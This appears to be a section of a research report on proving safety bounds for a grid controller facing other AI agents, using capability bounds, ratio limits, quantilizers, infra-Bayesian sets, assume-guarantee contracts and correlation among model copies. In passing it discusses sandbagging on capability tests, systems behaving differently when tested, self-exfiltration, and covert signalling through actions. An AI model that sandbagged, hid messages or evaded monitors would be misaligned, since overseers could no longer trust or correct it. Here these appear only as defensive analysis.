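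Testers may also fail to get a system's best performance. METR first tries a new system on practice tasks and chooses a *scaffold*, the software that gives an AI model tools and manages its work. It then runs each task six times and checks that the system had enough computing budget. This takes at least one to two weeks, whereas an opponent can spend months on one kind of battery, writing tools for it and training the system further.

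The gain from more training can be large. Epoch AI traced some of the confusion about Mythos Preview to two versions with the same name. An early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and the version Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. Several popular tests barely showed the difference because scores were already near the maximum. A world model that used the early version's score would already have been out of date when most people first heard of the system.

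Some systems might deliberately underperform on capability tests. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. This is reasonable evidence about a cooperative company's system, even though systems can behave differently when tested. An opponent, however, would not fill in the checklist or would lie on it.

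Opponents can also combine agents. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI systems could share the work. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but a thousand copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon can search a thousand parts of a battery's code in an hour. An opponent can also give the mathematics to GPT-6 Astra and the programming to Fable 5.1. The relevant score is the whole team's, and nobody has tested the whole team.

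The most capable systems may not appear in public results. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR recorded its observations on September 23 and published them on November 9. An operator who relied on published results during those 47 days would have missed this system.

Outsiders cannot easily learn how large this gap usually is. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay estimated from a graph in the assessment that two internal versions differed from public ones by about three weeks of progress. This is one reader's inference, and it applies to only one company.

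### A weak player that beats a strong one

Even an accurate rating doesn't limit what an agent can do to a particular opponent. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The attack still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps, and it also worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

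The attacking program is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs can beat it. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. No single rating can predict both the program's wins over KataGo, which would require a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, and its losses to amateurs, which would require a rating far below KataGo's.

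In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defenses, including repeatedly training KataGo against such attacks. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go should have been a favorable case for defense, since its rules are fixed and KataGo learned by playing against an opponent trying to win.

The verified controller in the grid example could be vulnerable in the way KataGo was. An opponent with a low general score might have trained against a copy of the controller and found a sequence of swings that the controller handles badly. A modeler should therefore use test scores only to decide which actions the opponent has, never to assume that it will use them poorly. Once the proof covers every use of two captured batteries, even an attacker that trained against the controller can't do better than the bound with two batteries.

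This doesn't fully solve the problem, because capturing a battery is itself a contest between an attacker and the battery's defenses. An agent that scores badly on ExploitGym could still have learned one trick that works on this make of battery. The modeler can look for such tricks by training attackers against the real device, but a failed search again gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

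### Guarantees that expire

Other agents will improve, so a certificate that relies on a capability bound should state when it expires. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to deploy systems for a limited time offers a way to apply this expiry date, which can be estimated from how fast measured capability is growing.

For the 1% target, the certificate has to allow for an opponent who captures two batteries, which gives a failure probability of 0.005. The remaining 0.005 can cover the chance that the opponent captures three or more, even if that always causes a blackout. Suppose that capturing three would take human experts $L$ hours. Under the same assumption about odds as before, an opponent with horizon $h$ succeeds with probability $h/(h+L)$, which is at most 0.005 if $L$ is at least $199h$. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, the certificate expires after

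$$d\,\log_2\frac{L}{199\,h_0}\ \text{months}.$$

Faisal gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. If $h_0$ is 40 hours and the operator has hardened the batteries enough that capturing three would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of one expert's work, then the horizon may rise to 161 hours, which is two doublings away.

| What the operator allows for | Certificate lasts |
|---|---|
| The measured horizon is exactly right | 7.2 months |
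| The true horizon is 2.3 times as high | 2.9 months |
| The opponent's system is also 47 days ahead of published results | 1.4 months |

Six weeks is short when one new evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The date also depends on steady growth, and progress sometimes jumps. A model seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was on cyber tests, would use up nearly all of even the longest period in the table. No one has checked the assumed curve at 32,000 hours either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore may not mean steady progress toward harder attacks.

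Specialists' forecasts offer little reassurance. In January, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the horizon reached 40 hours by November and had been doubling every 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours no later than about September. A certificate with an expiry date based on the median forecast would have stayed in force about four months too long.

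Making the batteries harder extends the date by only 3.6 months for each doubling of $L$, so to add ten years the operator would have to multiply the experts' work by about ten billion. A hardware cap needs no such increase, because its bound doesn't change when the opponent improves.

The operator also cannot enforce a capability bound the way it enforces a cap. Developers can partly enforce one by withholding their strongest systems, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but this doesn't restrict systems that an opponent has built or stolen. The operator can at least agree in advance to withdraw the certificate early if any system passes the 161-hour threshold, provided someone can measure horizons that long.

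When the certificate expires, the operator needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the opponent's skill, such as disconnecting the batteries or buying 200 MW of reserve. Such a guarantee is therefore most useful as a stopgap, for instance while engineers install caps.

### The range guaranteed-safe AI is meant for

In a reply to critics of guaranteed-safe AI, Ammann described the range of capability the approach is meant to handle. The range starts above the level at which AI would give rogue actors significant help in causing large-scale harm, and ends below the level at which it could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Systems in this range might be able to manipulate people, copy themselves out of their developers' control and spread like malware, or do research to improve themselves. Ammann expects today's tests and training methods to be inadequate for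 them.

One critic replied that if such systems can exploit human psychology, a guarantee would seem to need a sound model of psychology, which nobody knows how to build. The alternative is to use the systems only where a proof can show that an answer is correct and unique, and the critic asked how much economically valuable work that would leave. Ammann doesn't claim that the approach addresses every risk.

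The upper limit is also a capability bound. Ammann states it for the system the developers are trying to contain, and they can decide not to build one that exceeds it. In a shared world, the limit also has to hold for every other agent that can affect the grid, including those the developers have never tested. Time horizons on software tasks don't measure the ability to discover new physical principles, so the operator can't use them to calculate when the limit will stop holding.

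## Limiting how far another AI departs from a known policy

An operator may know how another company's battery system usually behaves without trusting it to behave that way every time. In the grid example, the probability of failure per period is 0.00015 under the fitted model and 1 in the unrestricted worst case. Between these extremes, a modeler can assume that the other agents follow some policy within a stated distance of a known *reference policy* $\sigma_0$. The proof then has to hold for every policy within that distance. Unlike a capability bound, this limit doesn't need revising whenever the agents become more skilled, as long as something keeps them close to the reference.

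The most useful distance for a safety proof is a ratio. Let $h$ be a complete record of what every agent observed and did. Its probability is $W(h)\,\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(h)$ is the product of the probabilities with which the other agents chose their actions in $h$. The factor $W(h)$ covers chance events and the verified system's choices, so it doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Suppose that no record is more than $k$ times as likely as the reference makes it, so that $\sigma(h)\le k\,\sigma_0(h)$ for every $h$. Adding up the records that end in failure gives

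$$F(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_{h\text{ fails}}W(h)\,\sigma(h)\;\le\;k\sum_{h\text{ fails}}W(h)\,\sigma_0(h)=k\,F(\pi,\sigma_0).$$

The verifier therefore analyzes only the reference policy and multiplies the result by $k$, which is much easier than searching through every policy in the set.

| Overall ratio $k$ | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.015 |
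| 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 6,800 | 1 |

No smaller multiple would be sound, because the other agents could make every behavior that causes a blackout exactly $k$ times as likely. An operator who can tolerate a failure probability of 1% needs $k$ to be at most 68.

The same $k$ applies to every event, including harms that the specification omits because nobody has thought of them. If the reference policy has run for 300,000 independent periods without causing harm of any kind, its rate of harm is below about 0.00001 by the $3/N$ rule. With $k=100$, the other agents' rate is then below 0.001 under the same conditions.

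However, the bound multiplies any error in the reference. If the batteries' usual swing probability is really 0.2, the reference failure probability is 0.0064, and a ratio of 100 allows a failure probability of up to 0.64. The limit also assumes that an agent never does anything the reference never does. An attack through an undiscovered software flaw has a reference probability of 0, so the model excludes it whatever the ratio.

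### Many small departures

Limiting each battery separately may be easier. Suppose each may at most double its swing probability, from 0.1 to 0.2, and they still swing independently. The worst-case failure probability is then the 0.0064 already calculated, about 43 times the reference value. A verifier that multiplied the ten factors of 2 would get $k=1{,}024$ and a much looser bound of 0.15.

The product is a loose bound because the factor of 1,024 applies only when all ten batteries swing. Under the reference policy, 94% of failures involve exactly six swings. Doubling each battery's swing probability makes exactly six swings $2^6\times(0.8/0.9)^4\approx40$ times as likely, since the other four batteries become slightly less likely to stay still. If this structure is known, the verifier should recompute the worst case directly. The figure of 0.0064 depends on the batteries swinging independently.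 If they coordinate, batteries that each swing a fifth of the time can cause a failure in a third of periods.

Ratios also multiply over time. Suppose a blackout happens only if the batteries make one particular move in the morning and another in the evening, and the reference makes each with probability 0.01, independently. The reference then causes a blackout on one day in 10,000. Limiting the ratio to 100 for the whole day keeps the probability of a blackout to at most 1%. If the limit of 100 instead applies to each move separately, the agents can make both moves with certainty.

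Even a ratio limit of 2 allows large departures from the reference policy if an agent makes many choices. If a battery's reference policy is to toss a coin between charging and discharging, a ratio of 2 lets the battery choose either one with certainty. Over 20 periods, it could send any 20-bit message to another system, although the reference policy would produce that message by chance only about once in a million tries. A certificate that relies on a ratio therefore has to state whether the limit covers one action, one period or the whole life of the certificate.

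### Quantilizers

Some agents would stay within a known ratio by design. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Actions in that fraction are at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, and all others are never picked, so $k=1/q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected loss from relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from relying on the reference, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

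This holds for any utility function. Suppose a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ controls all ten batteries, and its utility function rewards only blackouts. Behaviors that cause a blackout make up 0.015% of the reference distribution, so all of them are in the top 1%. The quantilizer picks one of them with probability $0.015/1$, or 1.5%, which is the most the ratio bound allows. If ten owners each ran a separate quantilizer with $q=0.1$, every battery could be certain to swing, and the grid would fail.

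Taylor originally aimed to make an AI system safer for its own designers, whose stated goals might leave something out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when an action may be far worse than the stated reward suggests, but not much better. If an action may be far better but not much worse, either imitating the reference or maximizing the reward gives a better guarantee. If errors may be large in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

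Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, an agent earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop forward without falling. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the designer's real goal than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. They substantially beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. An owner in a competitive market may therefore see little reason to use one. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they followed the intended distribution only approximately and don't provide the exact ratio a proof needs.

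MIRI adds that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of reference policy and do badly in repeated games, where the ratios multiply as in the morning and evening example. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the reference policy fails 2% of the time, a ratio of 50 already raises the bound on failure to 100%, which makes it vacuous.

### Limits on an average distance

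Machine-learning engineers more often use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far a policy has moved:

$$D(\sigma\,\|\,\sigma_0)=\sum_h \sigma(h)\ln\frac{\sigma(h)}{\sigma_0(h)}.$$

Here, $h$ is what the agents do in one period. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often the agent behaves in each way and measured in nats. This average can be small even when a few ratios are very large, if those behaviors are rare enough.

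Let $p$ be the reference probability of failure. The highest failure probability $\delta$ that a divergence limit of $d$ nats allows is the solution above $p$ of

$$\delta\ln\frac{\delta}{p}+(1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-p}=d.$$

For the grid, $p$ is 0.00015. If $\delta$ is 0.16, the first term is about 1.12 and the second about −0.15, so they add up to 0.97. A limit of one nat therefore still permits a failure probability of about 0.16.

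| Divergence limit | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.001 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.004 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.024 |
| 1 nat | 0.16 |
| 8.8 nats | 1 |

To meet the 1% target, the operator would need a divergence limit of about 0.03 nats. A ratio limit protects much better against rare failures. An agent with an overall ratio of 100 may have a divergence as high as $\ln 100$ (4.6 nats) and still can't raise the failure probability above 0.015.

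*Total variation distance*, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets the failure probability rise from 0.00015 to 0.01015. The limit is useful only if it is about as small as the failure probability the operator wants to guarantee.

### Acting on sets of distributions

Each of these limits defines a set of distributions around a reference that the modeler already knows. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a more general theory of how to learn and act when an agent knows only a set of possible distributions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) motivates the theory by explaining that no agent can include every possible environment in its prior, so the true one may be missing. This is especially likely in a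 world with other capable agents, because of the grain of truth problem. A 2021 interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP mentions the further difficulty that the environment may simulate an agent's later actions and reward or punish it in advance.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution always stays inside the set, even if it changes over time or in response to the agent's past actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages investments while adversaries study its past trades and try to profit at its expense. The system may have no exact model of these adversaries but still know some limits on how they can affect prices.

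The theory values an action by its *worst-case expectation*, the lowest average reward that any distribution in the action's credal set would give. For a credal set $C$ and a reward $f(x)$ that depends on the outcome $x$, this is

$$L_C(f)=\min_{P\in C}\;\sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

The agent chooses the action that makes this value highest. If $f$ is 1 when the grid survives and 0 when it fails, then $1-L_C(f)$ is the worst-case bound that a verifier would prove for the same set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that this rule is mathematically the same as a game between two opposed players, though the opponent only expresses caution about unquantifiable uncertainty. On the grid, however, the opponent may be real. As in the north–south game, choosing at random can give a better worst case than any fixed choice.

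The main theorems concern *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the highest reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true credal sets from the start. For a large class of hypotheses with a linear structure, Kosoy proves that total regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Appel and Kosoy extend this to multi-step problems, proving a bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions.

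An agent with low regret can also benefit when the others behave well. It could consider several hypotheses, such as that the ratio never exceeds 10, 100 or 1,000. If several are true, its average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds what the most favorable of them guarantees. But a hypothesis is true only if it holds in every round. If an opponent behaves well for 999 rounds and attacks in the next, the hypothesis with the limit of 10 is false, and the theorem no longer guarantees the reward based on it.

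Low regret is also a weak guarantee against rare disasters. If each blackout reduces reward by one unit, regret of $\sqrt{N}$ permits about 1,000 extra blackouts in a million rounds, ignoring constants. For a verifier, the worst-case expectation over a known set is therefore more useful than the learning theorems.

Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, though only for small problems in which no state carries over between rounds. To keep computation manageable, the agent stores only the corners of each set, which is enough because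 the worst case always occurs at a corner. It also tracks the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out. Otherwise, the least favorable member of the set could change after an observation, and the agent might abandon a plan that was best when it started.

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two options, one that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another that pays 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the option that pays more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct expectation did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

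When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected that proportion. Each wrong choice in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent made the equivalent of 99 wrong choices and the Bayesian agent made one. A grid controller with the same caution might hold back reserve capacity for years to guard against attacks that never happen.

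Critics also object that, when extended to agents that are part of the physical world, the theory implies that an agent can never prefer that some computation not exist, even one that amounts to suffering. That problem concerns an agent's values, so it doesn't affect a verifier that only uses the worst-case expectation. Choosing which set to use is a harder problem for a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as one way to include nondeterminism in a world model, but the theory doesn't determine how large the set for another AI system should be.

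### Where a limit could come from

The strongest justification for a value of the ratio $k$ comes from the procedure that turns a system's outputs into actions. Suppose an unchanged reference model draws 100 joint schedules for the ten batteries at random, and a more capable AI picks one of them. The chance that any particular schedule is among the 100 is at most 100 times its reference probability, so $k$ is at most 100 however the AI chooses. The AI can cause a blackout only if at least one of the 100 schedules would cause one, and the probability of that is 0.0146.

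A choice among 100 schedules carries at most 6.6 bits of information, so limiting the number of candidates is similar to Ammann's proposal to limit a confined system's influence to a few bits. In this example, the bound becomes vacuous at about 13 bits. An operator that can recognize a dangerous schedule should reject it. Limiting the number of candidates is most useful against dangers that nobody can recognize in advance.

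A modeler with the weights of both the reference and the current system can compute the ratio for any given output exactly. The proof requires the largest ratio over all outputs, though, and there are too many outputs to check one by one. Limiting the ratio for each token doesn't help much, because a ratio of 1.01 per token can compound to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A sampling program could instead keep a running product of the ratios, restrict each choice so that the product never exceeds 100, and follow the reference once the product reaches that limit. This would enforce an overall $k$ of 100, but the operator would have to trust the program, and the owner would have to run both models all the time.

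Training penalties are a weaker source of such a bound. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing its divergence from an earlier version, the reference. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the policy with the best total score gives each output at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. A weight of 0.25 would give $k\approx55$ and a failure bound of 0.008, whereas a weight of 0.1 would give $k\approx22{,}000$ and a vacuous bound. Real training only approximates the best policy, so a certificate can't rely on these figures. Carey shows that some combinations of imitation and reward can lead to unlimited losses, because an agent that settles on a single action may pick one the reference almost never takes.

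The measured divergence is also an average over the training prompts. An average of one nat could mean no change on 89% of prompts and 8.8 nats on the other 11%, which is enough to make a blackout certain on those prompts. An opponent who can influence what the system reads can supply prompts of the second kind. The average also doesn't cover prompts that were absent from training. A single added reminder can greatly change what a system does, as it did in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident.

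Testing could estimate a ratio for one kind of event but not for all kinds. For example, if 200 independent runs include no blackout, the $3/N$ rule puts the failure probability below 0.015, the same bound that a ratio of 100 gives. But this bound comes from the tests alone, so the reference adds nothing. The bound also has all the weaknesses of a fitted model, and an update to the system can make the estimate wrong. The rates of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario imply a ratio of at least 3.7 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, for a single agent.

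For an opponent's system, the modeler usually has no source for a limit, because the opponent hides the weights and gains nothing by staying close to a policy that the operator knows. If the operator controls the connection, it can still impose a limit by drawing the 100 schedules itself and letting the opponent's system choose only among them. The action interface then enforces the limit on the ratio, whatever software the opponent runs, as long as the batteries can't do anything except follow the chosen schedule.

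## Copies and opponents that come with proofs

An operator can limit another agent from outside by drawing the schedules itself. The agent's owner can also supply a limit by proving a property of the system and handing over the proof. If the owner of each of the ten batteries proves that its software never lets the battery swing by more than 10 MW, the worst-case bound falls to 0, as it does with hardware caps.

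Such a proof usually has conditions. The software might limit the battery's swing to 10 MW only while the grid's frequency is normal, and otherwise switch to an emergency mode that allows the full 20 MW. The frequency stays normal only while the total swing is at most 100 MW. Whether each battery stays within 10 MW therefore depends on whether the others do, so a proof about all ten seems circular.

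### Guarantees that depend on each other

Computer scientists handle such circles with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which they prove that each component guarantees something on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way. On the grid, the verifier proves two statements:

1. A battery swings by at most 10 MW in any period if the total swing was at most 100 MW in every earlier period.
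2. Ten swings of at most 10 MW add up to at most 100 MW.

The first period has no earlier periods, so every battery keeps to its limit and the total is at most 100 MW. Every battery therefore keeps to its limit in the second period too and, by the same reasoning, in every later period. The copies share one policy, so the verifier has to prove the first statement only once. It examines a single battery with ten charge levels instead of the $10^{10}$ combined states of all ten batteries.

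The delay of one period is essential. If the verifier had proved only that each battery keeps to its limit when the others keep to theirs in the same period, all ten could break their limits at once without contradicting the proof. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an extreme case with two systems that may do anything. Each satisfies a property if we assume that property, but both can still violate it. The rule in *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) avoids this problem by requiring each guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than its assumption.

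Even with the delay, the argument works only for *safety properties*, which a system can break only at a definite moment. If the batteries ever broke their limits, there would be a first period in which one did, and the proof rules that period out. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, so there is no definite moment at which a system breaks it. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two tiny programs that share two numbers, $c$ and $d$, both starting at 0. One program repeatedly sets $c$ to $d$, and the other repeatedly sets $d$ to $c$.

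Each program keeps its own number at 0 as long as the other does, and together they keep both at 0. Each program also guarantees that its number will eventually become 1 if the other's does, but when they run together, neither number ever becomes 1. Similarly, if two battery systems each restart after a blackout only once the other has supplied power, both could wait forever without either breaking its guarantee.

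A verifier can sometimes repair the argument by finding an order in which each part depends only on earlier ones. In a processor, for example, one instruction may need the result of another. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, proved that every instruction in one design eventually finishes. An instruction waits only for instructions that entered earlier, so the proof for those entering at time $t$ can assume progress for all that entered up to time $t-1$. The proof covers any number of execution units, which is useful when nobody knows how many copies there will be. The operator could similarly number the batteries and have each wait only for those with lower numbers, as long as the first can start without help.

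Contracts between copies can also permit useful actions that a worst-case analysis forbids. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. If a certified obligation commits the second agent to 0, the first can safely choose 1. The paper's method certifies each set of obligations as a whole, and the agents then learn which certified set earns the most reward. On the grid, one contract could let five batteries swing by 20 MW each while the other five stay idle, for the same total of 100 MW.

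### What counts as a copy

The proof about one battery extends to the others only if they are copies. They need the same weights, which a shared name doesn't guarantee, since Anthropic had two versions of Claude Mythos Preview with quite different abilities. They also need the same surrounding code, including the settings for sampling outputs. Their prompts and other inputs may differ but must be of a kind the proof covers. They need the same permissions, because a copy with an administrator's password can take actions that the original can't. Nobody may tamper with any of this after the verifier has checked it.

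The verifier should make the assumption as weak as the proof allows, because its wording affects how much goes wrong when one copy fails these conditions. With limits of 10 MW, one altered copy that swings by 20 MW pushes the total above 100 MW. The frequency then leaves its normal range, the other nine batteries switch to emergency mode, and the total could reach 200 MW. With limits of 8 MW, the total stays below 100 MW, as it did with one bypassed cap, so the other nine keep to their limits. If the verifier had instead assumed that every battery keeps to 8 MW, this one breach would have voided all the other batteries' guarantees, even though the grid was in no danger.

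Nobody yet knows how to prove guarantees like these directly for large AI models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of verification methods, found no general way to verify arbitrary groups of agents piece by piece and lists contracts for language-model agents as an open challenge. A practical proof would more likely cover a small program between the model and the battery, like the containment layer that Moon and Varshney verified. The batteries would then need identical copies of that program, but their models could differ.

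### Copies known only by their statistics

Without such a program, an operator may know only how often each battery swings. In the running example, each of the ten batteries swings with probability 0.1. If they swing independently, the grid fails with probability 0.00015. If they are identical copies that receive identical inputs and use no private randomness, either all ten swing or none does, so the grid fails with probability 0.1, about 680 times as often.

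Perfect copying is not the worst case, because ten swings are more than a blackout needs. Let $N$ be the number of batteries that swing in a period. Its mean is $10\times0.1=1$ however the batteries depend on one another. Every failure involves at least six swings, so

$$1=\mathbb{E}[N]\ge 6\Pr(N\ge6),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Pr(N\ge6)\le\tfrac16.$$

The batteries reach this bound if six of the ten, chosen at random, swing together in one period out of six and none swings in the other periods. Each battery then swings with probability $\tfrac16\times\tfrac6{10}=0.1$, as required, and the grid fails with probability 1/6.

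Using many small batteries no longer helps once we drop the assumption that they act independently. With 100 batteries of 2 MW, the mean number of swings is 10 and failure requires 51, so the bound on the probability of failure is 10/51, or about 0.2. To meet a 1% target with ten batteries and no assumption about dependence, the operator would need each one to swing with probability at most 0.006.

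Data on how often two batteries swing together can lower the bound. Ten batteries form 45 pairs, and a failure includes at least 15 pairs that swing together. If any two batteries swing together with probability $r$, the expected number of such pairs is $45r$, so the probability of failure is at most $45r/15=3r$. When every pair is independent, $r=0.01$ and the bound is 0.03. The failure probability reaches this bound if six random batteries swing with probability 0.03, exactly one swings with probability 0.82, and none does with probability 0.15. A test of any two of these batteries would show perfect independence, yet the grid would fail 200 times as often as with ten fully independent ones.

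| Correlation between any two batteries | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The bound falls again at high correlations because the batteries then have to swing in groups larger than six, and larger groups can swing less often if the individual probabilities stay the same.

The bounds that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute without assuming independence come from a general version of this calculation. Their June 2026 method finds the highest probability of a broken rule over every joint distribution that fits the known individual probabilities. In their example, an agent removes private data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1.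 If these events are independent, the agent leaks private data with probability

$$0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272.$$

In the worst case, the removal fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, and the probability is $0.1+0.2=0.3$. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one only if it didn't assume independence.

An exact calculation needs one unknown for every combination of events, which is 1,024 for ten batteries and doubles with each added battery. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a smaller problem that tracks only single events and pairs, and they prove that its answer is never below the true worst case. In tests on two sets of agent runs, their method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the chosen limit. A method that treated the events as independent blocked 60 to 70% of these actions in one set and 79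 to 92% in the other. The tests covered only small cases because the researchers needed the exact answer for comparison. Most of the probabilities were randomly generated.

They also assume that an attacker can't change the individual probabilities. This may be reasonable for a cooperative company's copies, but an opponent can raise its batteries' swing probability from 0.1 to 1, and the bound of 1/6 no longer applies.

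### How strongly AI systems are correlated

Recent experiments suggest that copies of one AI system are far from independent. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in groups of four. Each copy had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. When the four prompts contained the same random identifier, all four copies made the same choice in 91% of groups. If the copies had chosen independently, this would have happened in 19% of groups.

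The copies behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. When each copy was given a private random number, their choices became nearly independent. Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently helped less, since groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time.

Giving copies different identifiers caused another problem if the identifiers began with their creation time, as a common type does. All current identifiers of this type fall about 1/157 of the way through the range, so 95% of the copies took part instead of a third. If ten battery systems followed the same rule with such identifiers and a target of 0.1, all ten would swing, because 1/157 is less than 0.1. A verifier relying on the bound of 1/6 would have assumed a swing probability that was wrong by a factor of ten. An opponent who could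 choose the identifiers could also choose which batteries swing.

The operator can prevent this by generating the random numbers itself and giving each copy a fresh one. Ezaki and colleagues found that the systems they tested almost always followed such numbers. Copies also need different inputs to carry out a contract that gives them different roles, such as five batteries that may swing and five that stay idle, because with identical inputs they would all take the same role.

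Buying systems from several companies helps less than one might hope. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured errors on factual questions. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.68}\approx1.4$$

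independent ones. Training on preferred answers, a standard step in making chatbots, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model. Nobody has shown that batteries would behave like answers to quiz questions. If they did, though, the table above shows that going from 0.68 to 0.40 would barely change the worst case.

The models in that comparison were small, but better models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection. An operator could therefore have near-copies without knowing it. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found more correlation between two highly capable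 models from different companies than between two weak ones from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The measured figure is based on only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups with the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail.

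Diversity can still help. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of one program in three programming languages and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. An operator who wants three separately written limiters for each battery can expect a real improvement, but a mistake in the specification could affect all three.

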